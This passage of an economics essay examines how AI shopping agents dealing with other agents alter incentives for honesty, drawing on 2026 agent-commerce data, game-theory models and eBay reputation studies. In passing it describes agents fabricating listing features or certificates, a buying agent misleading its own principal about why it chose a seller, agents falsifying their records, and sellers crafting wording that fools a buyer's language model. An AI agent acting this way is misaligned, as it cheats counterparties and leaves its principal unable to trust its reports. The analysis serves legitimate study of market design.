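# How an internet dominated by agent-to-agent interaction changes incentives for honesty

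## AI agents as buyers and sellers, and what honesty means in a market

An AI agent is software that takes actions such as searching, writing listings, bargaining or paying on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. In 2026 Meta, OpenAI, Google and others gave consumers agents that can complete a purchase, and some retailers used their own agents to sell. When a buyer's agent deals with a seller's agent, each is the other's counterparty, and most of the information either has about the deal comes from text that the other side had a reason to slant.

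Trade has always involved claims that one side cannot fully check. The seller of a laptop knows whether it overheats, but the buyer doesn't. Economists call this difference in relevant knowledge an information asymmetry. Guarantees, inspections and courts all help. Online, traders depend much more on reputation systems, which are records of past conduct, usually star ratings and reviews, that future counterparties can see. The designers of these systems had human users in mind, who get tired of comparing shops and mostly have one name and one account.

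Agents change that setting mainly by making the work of trading cheap. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that software can find prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. Whether honesty is still profitable once those tasks cost almost nothing is a separate question, and it helps to first identify where in a purchase dishonesty could be profitable.

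### One purchase, from search to rating

Suppose a student tells her agent to buy a refurbished laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and a healthy battery, to arrive by Friday, for no more than $600. That limit is her reservation price, the most she will pay. A small refurbishing firm also has an agent, which writes its listings and answers enquiries. The firm's reservation price for the laptop, the least it will accept, is $480.

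1. Search. The buyer's agent queries several marketplaces and ranks the results. The seller gains if its laptop turns up where it doesn't belong, say because the listing carries a newer model's name. A marketplace gains if it passes off a paid placement as the best match.

2. Listing. The agent reads the specifications, the condition grade and the reviews. Writing "new battery" over a worn one raises both the price and the chance of a sale. Advertising an attribute that the product does not have is fabrication. The seller may also have written some of the reviews.

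3. Question. The buyer's agent asks how many times the battery has been charged. The seller's agent can answer with any number it likes, at no cost, and the buyer can't test the answer until the box arrives. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

4. Offer. Any price between $480 and $600 leaves both sides better off, so they have $120 to divide. The seller's agent can invent another interested buyer. The student's agent can invent a cheaper rival offer, or a budget of $500.

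5. Payment. The student's agent pays, within limits she has set. The seller could slip in a fee that nobody mentioned, and a fraudulent buyer could pay with a stolen card or claim an authority to spend that it lacks.

6. Delivery. The firm can ship a worse machine than the one it described, or report the parcel as sent while it sits in the warehouse. The buyer can lie here as well, by claiming that the laptop arrived broken and demanding the money back. Shahidi and colleagues count fake listings and card chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a complaint) among the first-order problems of online trade already.

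7. Rating. The student's agent posts a review. A seller might offer a discount for five stars. A buyer might threaten one star to get a partial refund.

Human traders do all of these things. The buyer's side can gain from lying at four of the seven steps, a point that discussions of honest selling tend to leave out.

### Lies, misleading truths, silence and broken promises

The seller's agent lies if it calls the battery new when the firm's records show otherwise. This is the easiest form of dishonesty to catch if there is an independent record to check the claim against.

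A true statement can also mislead. "Battery tested, charges to 100%" may be accurate but omit how long the charge lasts, and fact-checking it won't reveal the omission. Shahidi and colleagues note that advertising relies on puffery, meaning vague praise that nobody could disprove, and on selective disclosure. They expect agents to be much less influenced by such ads than people are. That seems plausible for puffery, since an agent can ignore the adjectives. Selective disclosure is harder to handle because the agent has to notice what is missing.

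Withholding means saying nothing, and whether it is dishonest depends on what the other side is entitled to know. Most people would call it deceit if the refurbisher kept quiet about a cracked hinge. But the student's agent is doing its job when it keeps quiet about her $600 limit, and Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold information strategically to get better prices. The usual remedy for silence is to ask a good question. An agent can easily ask forty, but it has to know which ones to ask.

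A buyer can't check on Monday whether a seller will keep a promise to deliver by Friday. The seller may mean it and fail, or may never have meant it, and no check before the deal can show which. The buyer can instead rely on the seller's record of keeping earlier promises, or on a penalty large enough to discourage breaking this one.

A software agent can state a falsehood without any plan to deceive, because its language model made up a detail. The student gets a bad battery whether the agent lied or made a mistake. For the study of incentives, intent matters less than who profits while the false statement goes uncorrected and who bears the loss once it is discovered. A firm that sells more laptops because its agent invents features has little reason to fix the agent.

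### Honest to whom

The student's agent speaks to the refurbisher and also reports back to the student, and it can be truthful to one and not to the other. An agent that told the seller "she'll go up to $600" would be honest with the seller but would serve the student badly. An agent could also deal truthfully with every seller and then tell the student that it had picked the best laptop on the market, when it had picked only from sellers who pay the agent's maker a commission.

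That second failure is hard to detect from outside. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* describes a shopper whose agent compares insurance policies, negotiates and buys one at a price she likes. She cannot tell whether it was the best offer or whether the agent had an incentive to push a sponsored policy.

Whose interests a shopping agent serves can depend on who supplies it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which the user controls and takes from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. Borrowed agents are convenient and work well with the platform's own systems, but they may steer the shopper towards whatever suits the platform. A shopper can also be passed from one agent to another during a single purchase. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide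 How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), when a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Gemini, Google's assistant, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket.

### How much agents actually buy in late 2026

AI agents do very little buying and selling so far. The best snapshot is from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, 27 to 30 November 2026, the busiest time of year for online shops.

Reports on that weekend mix up several measures. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by Forter, a company that screens orders for fraud, separates traffic that an AI assistant refers, sales that AI influenced in some way, and orders that an agent places itself, from finding the product to paying. The large totals mostly count referrals and influenced sales. For example, Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites rose 91% from the year before, but that counts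 people who clicked on a link. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, while agents placed about one order in 6,150.

Other counts of completed purchases also put agents' share below 1%. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes several. Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consultancy Accenture's marketing arm, put agents' share of American purchases over the weekend at under 1%. The fraud-prevention firm Accertify found that agents placed orders at 55% of the retailers in its Black Friday sample but made well under 1% of the purchases. The share was below 0.5% at the payments company Adyen, which processed $49 billion that weekend (Adyen, 2026). Stripe, another payments company, recorded $20 million in agents' orders, according to a New York Times report cited in *AI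 Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). That is roughly 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe handled over the same weekend a year earlier. Some variation is expected because these firms serve different merchants and because some figures are shares of orders while others are shares of dollars (Forter's average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases).

Growth looks far more dramatic. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over the holiday period as in the 2025 peak season. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) cites a figure from Cheq, a security firm, showing a hundredfold surge in agent traffic. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a fourfold rise in a month on one commerce platform. All three companies sell services to merchants who are preparing for agents,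 and growth from almost nothing can produce a very large multiple. Meta's agent Muse, which placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last week of November, only launched in September.

The consultancy Bain also found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of visits to retailers' sites, according to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. The automated share of all web traffic would be a poor guide to how much agents trade, because it includes search crawlers and price scrapers, which have visited sites for decades but don't make deals.

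Deals with an agent on both sides are rarer still. In the week of 23 November, 80% of the agent orders that Forter saw went through a store's ordinary pages, with the agent filling in forms as a person would. The other 20% used a commerce protocol, a standard channel through which the store hands its checkout to the agent, but this doesn't require the seller to have an agent that answers questions or haggles. If Forter's network is typical, fewer than one purchase in five hundred involved even that much machine-to-machine contact. Tools for such deals are starting to appear, though. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) describes a Walmart gateway through which Muse looks for deals, and PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) covers tools that put a selling agent on smaller merchants' sites. Other retailers, including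 Amazon, block outside agents. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026) reports that retailers were unable to tie agents' visits to purchases, so many sellers can't yet say what the visits are worth.

Consumer caution also limits how much shopping is handed over to agents. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle a transaction for them. In an Accenture survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries, which Lichtenberg cites, 74% said they would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them, but 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping. The 9% figure is probably the better guide to behaviour. The caution has some basis. When Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable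 purchase or suggestion. Many of the agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, and a seller can easily exploit an agent with that weakness by staying silent about a defect.

An internet dominated by agents dealing with agents is still a projection. Oteh expects agents to make about 10% of purchases around Cyber Monday 2027. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) projects that "AI-driven commerce" will grow from roughly 3% of American online sales to 15% by 2030, but given what the payments companies see, that category must be much broader than agent-placed orders. Shahidi and colleagues expect most internet activity to originate from agents eventually, but give no date. Any of these projections could prove too cautious. On Forter's network, the share of agent orders placed through ordinary store pages rose from 15% in early September to 80% eleven weeks later,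 so the way agents buy can change within a season.

If half of shoppers let AI help them choose, sellers already have a reason to write for AI readers, whether the shopper or an agent completes the purchase. Adobe found that visitors who came from an AI source were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, so sellers have a strong incentive to win an assistant's recommendation, whether by honest or dishonest means.

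### Four costs that agents change

First, claims cost almost nothing to produce when an agent can write a tailored listing, a plausible review or a patient reply. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, where employers may receive so many AI-written cover letters that the right candidate becomes harder to pick out.

Checking claims also takes less effort. A buyer's agent can read every review of a product and compare sources for discrepancies that would take a person hours to find.

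An AI agent can search for alternatives by collecting many quotes at once and keeping many negotiations open for months, because it is limited by computing power rather than a person's time.

The last factor is how easy it is to create new identities. A seller banned from a platform can return under a new name, and one party can run many accounts that look independent, called a Sybil attack. Shahidi and colleagues expect these attacks to become harder to detect as agents get better at passing for people.

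These four changes pull in different directions.

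## What economic theory predicts when lying, checking and changing identity become cheap

Dishonest traders benefit when it becomes easier to make claims and change identity, while honest traders benefit when claims become easier to check. Economists have models of each effect, most of them decades old. These models assume that traders understand their market and act on what they know, which overstates people's abilities and may or may not be true of language-model agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments in which large language models behave much like the rational maximisers of economics textbooks, and other work that questions whether language models have stable preferences. They add that a slight difference between agents and people can grow large when many agents respond to each other.

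### A market of lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) imagined a used-car market in which only a car's owner knows how good it is. He showed that trade can stop completely even though every car is worth more to some buyer than to its owner.

Suppose refurbished laptops are worth between $0 and $1,000 to the firms that own them, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to buyers. At a price of $600, firms offer only laptops they value at $600 or less. These are worth an average of $300 to the firms and $450 to buyers, so a buyer who knows only these averages won't pay $600. If the price drops to $450, firms withdraw the laptops they value above $450, and the average value to buyers falls to about $338. At any price up to $1,000, the average laptop on offer is worth only three-quarters of its price to buyers.

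Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out as well as buyers' losses. Streb and Torrens (2012), in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, add that dishonest sellers make language uninformative, so an honest seller can't stand out by describing its goods accurately. Akerlof's solution was the merchant, who can tell good cars from bad, guarantee them, and profit from the gap between the price owners would accept and the price buyers would pay. A buyer's agent that reads repair logs could do part of the merchant's job.

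The market collapses only if buyers know that average quality is poor. An agent that believes the listings keeps paying $600 and loses $150 per laptop on average. Sales then stay high even though the honest firms with the best machines still stay out, so high sales volume is weak evidence of honesty when the buyers are software.

### When repeat business keeps a seller honest

Most sellers hope to sell again. In the standard model of how this affects quality, from Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), sellers expect future prices above their costs, and they keep quality high to protect those profits (as summarised in Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, 1989).

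Suppose a seller makes one sale per round. An honest sale earns a profit of 4, and a dishonest one, such as selling a worn battery as new, earns 6. The seller values profit in the next round at 0.9 times the same profit now, because later money is worth less and the seller may have left the market by then. If buyers catch a lie, they exclude the seller for good.

Permanent honesty is worth 4 + (0.9 × 4) + (0.9² × 4) and so on, which adds up to 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. Today's sale supplies 4 of that and the future supplies 36. A lie today adds 2 and puts the 36 at risk. If p is the chance that buyers catch the lie, lying pays when 2 is greater than 36p, so when p is below 1/18, or about 5.6%. The threshold is the same for a seller that plans to lie in every round. In general, with honest profit h, false profit d and a weight of δ on the next round, lying pays when

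p < (d − h)(1 − δ) / (δh).

This is encouraging for honesty, since buyers only have to catch one lie in eighteen. Agents that cross-check every claim should often catch that many, at least among claims that leave a record. But agents also affect the other terms in the formula.

The honest profit, h, is probably the most important. Suppose buyers' agents compare every shop, and competition cuts the honest profit from 4 to 1 while a lie still adds 2. The threshold rises from 5.6% to 22%. With an honest profit of 0.5 it is 44%, and with no profit the seller has nothing to lose. Good price comparison therefore weakens the incentive that keeps quality claims honest. (Learned collusion, where pricing software settles on prices above the competitive level, would have the odd side effect of strengthening it.)

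The weight sellers put on the future could rise or fall. If an established firm's agent sells so often that the next round counts 0.99 times as much as the current one, lying is profitable only when buyers catch fewer than about one lie in 200. For a shop that expects to close soon and gives the next round a weight of 0.5, lying is profitable unless buyers catch at least half its lies.

Speed creates another problem, because complaints take days to arrive while an agent can take orders in seconds. Suppose our seller gets a rush of orders before anyone has opened a box. Each lie adds 2 and exclusion costs 36, so with more than 18 orders the seller profits from lying on all of them, even if it is sure to be excluded. A marketplace can limit this by holding back payment, or by capping how much a seller can sell before its first reviews come in.

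Permanent exclusion is also harsh on honest firms whose software makes things up. Suppose such a firm's agent accidentally misdescribes one laptop in twenty, and buyers catch half of those errors. The firm is then excluded after about 40 sales on average, and its business is worth roughly 33 instead of 40. A more forgiving rule would protect the firm, but liars would then claim their lies were mistakes.

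All of this assumes that whoever decides whether to lie also bears the loss. When buyers exclude a shop that uses a language model as its agent, the shop bears the loss, not the model. The threat of exclusion therefore works only if the shop traces its lost sales to what its agent said and changes the agent.

### Free identities and the price honest newcomers pay

Exclusion does little to deter a seller that can register again under another name. If a new identity is free and buyers treat newcomers like everyone else, the liar keeps the extra 2 and loses nothing, so lying is profitable however often buyers catch it.

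Now suppose a new identity costs F. If buyers catch a liar, the liar pays F in the next round, which is equivalent to 0.9F today, and keeps selling. Lying is no longer profitable when 0.9pF is at least 2, which means F is at least 2/(0.9p).

| Chance that buyers catch a lie | Least that a new identity must cost |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 4.4 |
| 20% | 11.1 |
| 10% | 22.2 |
| 5.6% | 40 |

Checking and charging for new identities can substitute for each other, up to a point. In the last row, a new identity costs as much as an honest business is worth, and charging more would have no further effect because the seller would quit instead of paying.

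Honest newcomers also have to pay the cost of 4.4, which is more than the profit on a first honest sale. A student selling one old laptop would therefore lose money, while a firm that plans to trade for years can recover the cost through later sales.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines what happens when new names are free. In its model, traders meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two cheats earn nothing, and a cheat who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name. If names are fixed, cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous round is enough to keep nearly everyone cooperating. If new names are free, an offender can escape that punishment by returning as a newcomer.

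The remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established traders cheat newcomers some of the time and newcomers accept this, so a trader with a good name has something to lose by dropping it. If a share α of traders leaves each round and new ones replace them, the average payoff is about 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.95 when a tenth leave and 0.89 when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better. A stricter rule, under which everybody stops cooperating after a single offence, spares newcomers but fails as soon as someone cheats by mistake.

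The dues have to be something that software can't easily supply. A slow registration process or a long run of tiny honest sales takes a lot of attention from a person but very little effort from an agent, so a patient fraudster could build a hundred good reputations at once and use them all to cheat later. Money is harder to fake, but Friedman and Resnick showed that one fee for everyone can keep out poor honest traders and still be too small to deter rich cheats. A deposit that the seller forfeits for misconduct needs someone to judge the misconduct, as does a warrant, which is a deposit posted behind a single claim.

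In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary gives each person one name per marketplace and uses cryptography to certify the name without seeing it. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the page inside. With AI agents, the name would have to belong to the person or company the agent acts for, because anyone can copy an agent. That is simple enough for individuals, but a company can get a second name by setting up another company.

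All of these schemes also need a reliable record of past conduct, and raters may have to be paid to report honestly. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. They cite a model by Pei in which traders can manipulate their histories. In it, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived traders but can sometimes survive among traders with medium-length lives.

### What a seller can credibly say for free

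Some honesty is possible without reputation or penalties if the two sides want similar things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a seller relying on cheap talk can credibly report a range but not an exact value.

Suppose a battery's health is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The buyer wants an accurate estimate, and the seller wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. If the buyer believed exact figures, the seller would add 10 to each, so the buyer can't trust them. But the seller can credibly say "poor" when health is below 30 and "good" when it is above. The buyer then estimates 15 or 65. A seller whose battery is at 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so either word suits it equally. Sellers with worse batteries prefer "poor" and sellers with better ones prefer "good", so nobody gains by lying. A seller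 that wants only 5 extra points can credibly use three words, but one that wants 25 can't credibly tell the buyer anything about the battery's health.

A typical shop is in a worse position because it wants the sale whatever condition the battery is in. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) lists this among the cases in which every equilibrium is "babbling", meaning the buyer learns nothing from what the seller says.

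A shop with several products can still give useful advice about which one is better. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, earns the same from either, and faces a buyer who wants at most one. Saying truthfully which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A retailer's agent could therefore usefully compare the retailer's own laptops, even if its praise for any one laptop is uninformative. But a higher margin on one laptop would bias the comparison, and the buyer usually can't see the margins.

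However, something usually deters lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists three deterrents: penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying evidence, and people's dislike of lying. Sellers stay close to the truth when these deterrents are very strong, but make wildly inflated claims that convey little when they are almost absent. In between, nearly every seller exaggerates and buyers discount all claims accordingly, so an accurate seller does badly.

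Agents mostly reduce the effort of faking evidence, since they can produce a plausible inspection report in seconds. Whether they have anything like a person's reluctance to lie depends on how developers train them. A language model that refuses to state falsehoods makes lying harder for the firm that uses it, but the firm can switch to another model, and the firms that gain most from lying have the most reason to switch. Buyers' agents also need to know how much to discount sellers' claims. An agent that learned from mildly exaggerated listings may discount too little once every seller uses an agent to write more exaggerated ones.

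### Why cheap proof makes silence suspicious

The outcome is very different if the seller can prove its claims. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) defines a persuasion game as one in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence their decisions. A seller can stay silent but can't lie. Milgrom, and Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, began this line of work in 1981. Their central result, known as unraveling, is that buyers assume the worst about a silent seller, so sellers disclose what they know.

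Suppose batteries come in four equally common grades, 100, 80, 60 and 40, and buyers pay according to the grade they expect. If every seller keeps quiet, buyers expect the average, 70. Sellers with grades of 100 and 80 do better by showing a test result. Buyers then know that a silent seller has a 60 or a 40, so they expect 50. Sellers with a 60 now disclose too, and buyers infer that anyone still silent has a 40. The worst sellers therefore gain nothing by hiding their grade, and the others disclose without being forced to.

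Cheaper checking extends this process to lower grades. If proving a grade costs the equivalent of 15 points, the sellers with the top two grades disclose, but the seller with a 60 stays silent, because disclosing would net 45 and silence gets 50. Once the cost falls below 10 points, that seller discloses too. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect more honesty from markets full of agents.

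But the buyer has to know that the seller has the information. A refurbisher that never tested the battery has nothing to disclose, and if test results can only hurt its price, it may choose not to test. The buyer also has to notice that the information is missing and infer that it is bad. An agent that summarises whatever is on the page may not do this. A rule such as "no battery log, no purchase" would remove the need for inference, but only if someone thought to include batteries. Finally, the proof has to be hard to forge. A photograph of a test certificate used to be decent evidence, but a seller's agent can now generate one, so the buyer has to check with a source that the seller doesn't control.

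### Bargaining over facts that nobody can check

No log or certificate can show how much the student in the earlier example would pay for her laptop. She would pay up to $600, and the refurbisher would accept as little as $480. These limits are private, and both sides have a reason to misstate them.

The revelation principle, a basic result in the design of trading rules, seems to offer a solution. It holds that any outcome traders can reach by playing strategically under one set of rules can also be reached under rules that make telling the truth everyone's best choice. The proof adds a trusted mediator to any haggling game. The mediator asks both sides for their true limits, then plays the game on their behalf, bluffing exactly as they would have. Neither side gains by lying to the mediator, because the mediator already tells any lies that would benefit them.

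A shopping agent does this job for one side. The student can safely tell it that her limit is $600 if it keeps that number from the seller and opens with an offer of $500. If the agent belongs to a platform that passes her limit to merchants, she should give it a lower number. The principle requires a mediator committed to using her answer only as agreed, and few shoppers can verify that commitment.

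Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without an outside subsidy, no mediator can ensure that a buyer and a seller trade whenever a deal would benefit both, whatever rules it sets. The result applies when each side knows only the price they themselves would accept, either can walk away, and neither is sure beforehand that a worthwhile deal exists.

Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $400 to $800. Both write down a price, and if the student's is higher than the firm's, they trade halfway between the two. In the standard equilibrium, the student offers about $567, the firm asks for about $553, and they trade at $560. Both have misstated their limits, but the deal still goes through. If the firm's limit were $520, however, it would ask for $580 and the deal would fail, although both sides could have gained from it. Every deal with a total gain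 of less than $100 fails this way, which wastes about 16% of the possible gains. No other rule without a subsidy does better in this example.

More capable agents can't avoid this result, because the theorem already assumes perfect bargainers. Competition reduces the loss, since one trader's misstatement hardly moves the price when there are many others to deal with. Agents can keep many negotiations open at once, so the loss should shrink for standard goods. It will matter more for a used machine with one seller, or a custom contract.

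Agents could also make bargaining worse. Hadfield and Koh note that people often do well to delegate bargaining to someone less desperate for a deal than they are. People can only hire the negotiators available, but they may be able to make an AI agent almost as tough as they like. If both sides choose very tough agents, deals that two ordinary people would have made can fall through. Hadfield and Koh describe this as a possible race to the bottom.

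An agent trained to be honest even when lying would be more profitable would violate the theorem's assumptions, and two such agents could trade whenever a deal would benefit both sides. Their principals would still have an incentive to give the agents false limits or to buy less honest ones.

### Many buyers with the same weakness

Buyers' agents often run on the same few language models, so a seller whose lie works on one agent can reuse it on others that run on the same model. A con artist has to adapt to each human victim.

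Suppose a seller spends $5,000 on trials to find wording that makes one model overrate worn laptops, and earns an extra $20 from each buyer it fools. The seller breaks even at 250 buyers. If 1,000 buyers use that model in the four weeks before it is fixed, the lie earns $20,000. If the same buyers are spread evenly over ten models, and wording that fools one doesn't fool the others, each lie reaches 100 buyers and earns $2,000, which is less than the search cost. In general, searching for a lie pays when the search costs less than the gain per buyer times the number of buyers the seller can reach before a fix.

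A seller that can rent the model the buyer uses can also test thousands of deceptive listings on it without anyone noticing the failures. Testing a lie on people means using it on real customers, some of whom complain.

Fixes have the same economies of scale. If the model's provider removes the weakness after one week instead of four, the lie reaches about 250 buyers and the liar only breaks even. The provider may be able to pool complaints from all its users, so that one buyer's complaint about a bad laptop can protect the rest. In the repeated-dealing example, pooling raises p for every later sale. But the provider pays for the fix while its users get most of the benefit, so it will invest enough only if users can tell a well-defended agent from one that is easily deceived.

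Hadfield and Koh also worry about the effect on prices. When buyers in a large market make independent mistakes, the mistakes tend to cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. Copies of one agent all make the same mistake, so a seller that fools them can raise the market price of bad laptops. A market with many sellers could still be fragile if nearly all the buyers use one model.

### Agents that can read each other's code

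Programs can, in principle, inspect each other's code before a deal, while people can't inspect each other's intentions. Hadfield and Koh describe Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 idea of a program equilibrium, in which each side submits a program that can read the other's before acting.

In a single encounter with Friedman and Resnick's payoffs, both sides ordinarily cheat and earn nothing, because cheating is better whatever the other does. But suppose each side instead submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. Two such programs cooperate and earn 1 each. A side that submits anything else meets a program that cheats, and earns at most 0. Neither side gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even without reputation or a second meeting.

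The literal version breaks easily, since two honest programs that differ by one comment would cheat each other. Later work, which Hadfield and Koh also mention, uses programs that predict each other's actions instead of comparing text.

Neither approach suits language-model agents well. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read like a short program, and on instructions that the operator usually hides. A firm could disclose which model it uses but hide the instruction never to mention battery faults. Running a copy of the agent to predict its behaviour is also unreliable if the copy lacks those instructions. A more practical option would be to put the commitment in a small piece of ordinary code around the model, which the other side can check. For example, the code could refund the buyer automatically if the battery log contradicts the listing.

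An attestation is a signed, checkable statement that a particular fact holds or that a particular rule was followed. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows that what an attestation covers makes a large difference. In Xie's model, each principal gives its agent a mandate, a machine-enforced instruction about what the agent may offer or accept. The seller's agent estimates what the product is worth to the buyer and promises to leave the buyer a share η of that value. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate and insists on a share σ.

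Suppose both shares are 20%. The seller's agent estimates that the laptop is worth $700 to the student, so it charges $560. Her agent estimates $650 and won't pay more than $520. They can't trade, even though both agents have followed the same fairness rule. In general they trade only if (1 − η) times the seller's estimate is no more than (1 − σ) times the buyer's.

Attesting to the rule, by proving that the seller's software took 20% off its estimate, doesn't close the $40 gap, because the two sides disagree about the value. Attesting to the signal, meaning the evidence behind the $700 estimate, might close it. If the evidence persuades the student's agent to raise its own estimate to $700, it can accept $560. If the buyer instead worries that the seller ignored its own rule and charged whatever it thought she would pay, the seller needs to attest to the rule, because evidence for the estimate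 doesn't show how the price was set.

Sellers may offer too much evidence that justifies a higher price, because it can benefit them at the buyer's expense. They may offer too little proof of restraint, because it saves buyers the trouble of inspecting and the seller doesn't collect that saving. Xie's model also has a case in which proof of restraint helps both sides. Without it, the seller prices opportunistically and the buyer demands at least 25% of the estimated value. With it, the seller refrains, the buyer lowers that demand to 5%, and the seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10 before the cost of the proof. Xie chose these numbers to show that this can happen, and they don't come from an experiment.

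In the repeated version of Xie's model, an excessive offer damages the relationship even if the buyer rejects it, as long as the buyer can tell who made it. This gives a patient seller a reason to avoid such offers, unless it can reset its identity. Attestation is also limited to the code and inputs that the seller declares. If simple code sets the price while a language model handles the conversation, a buyer can verify the price rule, but the model's claims about the laptop are still cheap talk.

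### Lower transaction costs and their side effects

Shahidi and colleagues base their case for agents more on the attention agents can give to a choice than on proof. For example, many consumers choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and firms profit from the mistake. An agent that works out the cheapest plan makes that strategy less profitable. As agents send more demand to products that are good value, firms get clearer signals about what people want and more reason to invest in it. If Shahidi and colleagues are right, agents will make some kinds of deception unprofitable by removing the confusion it relies on, without having to catch anyone.

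Shahidi and colleagues don't promise low prices, though. Price differences between shops largely survived the internet, although many economists had expected easier search to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to respond to capable agents with more sophisticated obfuscation, which means making prices hard to compare. A seller might split a price into conditional fees, or create a slightly different model number for every shop. Each of the seller's statements could be true and checkable, so neither reputation nor attestation would prevent this. Agents can work through more of these tactics than people can, but the extra checking uses computing power, and sellers can easily add more complications.

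Shahidi and colleagues also warn of congestion, such as a flood of AI-written job applications. They expect platforms to respond with charges or limits, such as a fee per post. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge agents for crawling their pages. A fee also restores some of a message's value as a signal, because a sender who pays to make contact is more likely to be serious. Like identity fees, these fees burden small honest traders the most.

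Congestion could also weaken the unravelling argument, which relies on buyers treating silence as bad news. If thousands of agents each send an honest shop forty questions about its batteries, the shop may stop answering. A buyer's agent that gets no reply then can't tell whether the shop is hiding a fault or has too many enquiries to answer.

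## The record of ratings and reviews on human marketplaces

Economists have tested much of this theory on eBay, where strangers have sold to each other since 1995. The buyer usually pays before the seller ships, so the seller can easily cheat. For years the main safeguard was each trader's public score, the number of people who had praised the trader minus the number who had complained.

### What a good name is worth

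Highly rated sellers also tend to write better listings and stock better goods, so comparing them with low-rated sellers doesn't show what the score itself is worth. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) solved this by having one person sell under several names. Co-author John Swanson, a vintage postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and one complaint, prepared 200 matched pairs of postcard lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new identities.

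Lots under the established name sold 63% of the time, compared with 56% under the new names. Allowing for unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established seller, or about $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may also reflect buyers' own past dealings with Swanson, since his previous customers bid more actively on the established account's lots.

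The 8.1% measures the dues that newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's model of easily replaced identities, and it isn't large. If a seller saves $10 by shipping a worse lot and then has to start again under a new name, it takes about eight sales at the newcomer's lower price to cancel out that saving.

In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new identities and left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. Swanson then listed 35 more matched pairs. Sellers with complaints sold 40% of their lots and sellers without them sold 46%, a gap that could easily be chance, and the sellers without complaints didn't get higher prices either. Yet an early complaint is a useful warning. In older eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints got a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of their next sales, against 2.5% for those with one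 earlier complaint. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked at the overall score without clicking through to the details. The planted complaints also came from accounts with no history, so a careful buyer might have dismissed them.

### Sellers on their way out

The model in Cabral and Hortaçsu's *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* predicts that a seller makes less effort after the first negative rating, because the seller has less reputation left to protect. Sales and prices fall, more complaints follow, and sellers with bad records are more likely to leave, possibly to return under another name. eBay sellers' histories broadly fit this. In the published 2010 version, the average seller's sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week after the first negative rating, and later negative ratings arrived 25% faster. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative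 ratings than their lifetime average.

One would expect this if sellers cheat when they have little future business to lose. But a seller who is ill or running out of money would also ship late and then disappear, and buyers can't tell from ratings whether a seller planned a fraud or the shop was failing. Either way, a buyer should give recent complaints more weight than a lifetime score.

Cabral and Hortaçsu also describe sellers "buying a reputation". eBay added together the ratings a person earned as a buyer and as a seller, so someone could buy many cheap items, pay promptly, earn good ratings, and then start selling.

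### Adding refunds to ratings

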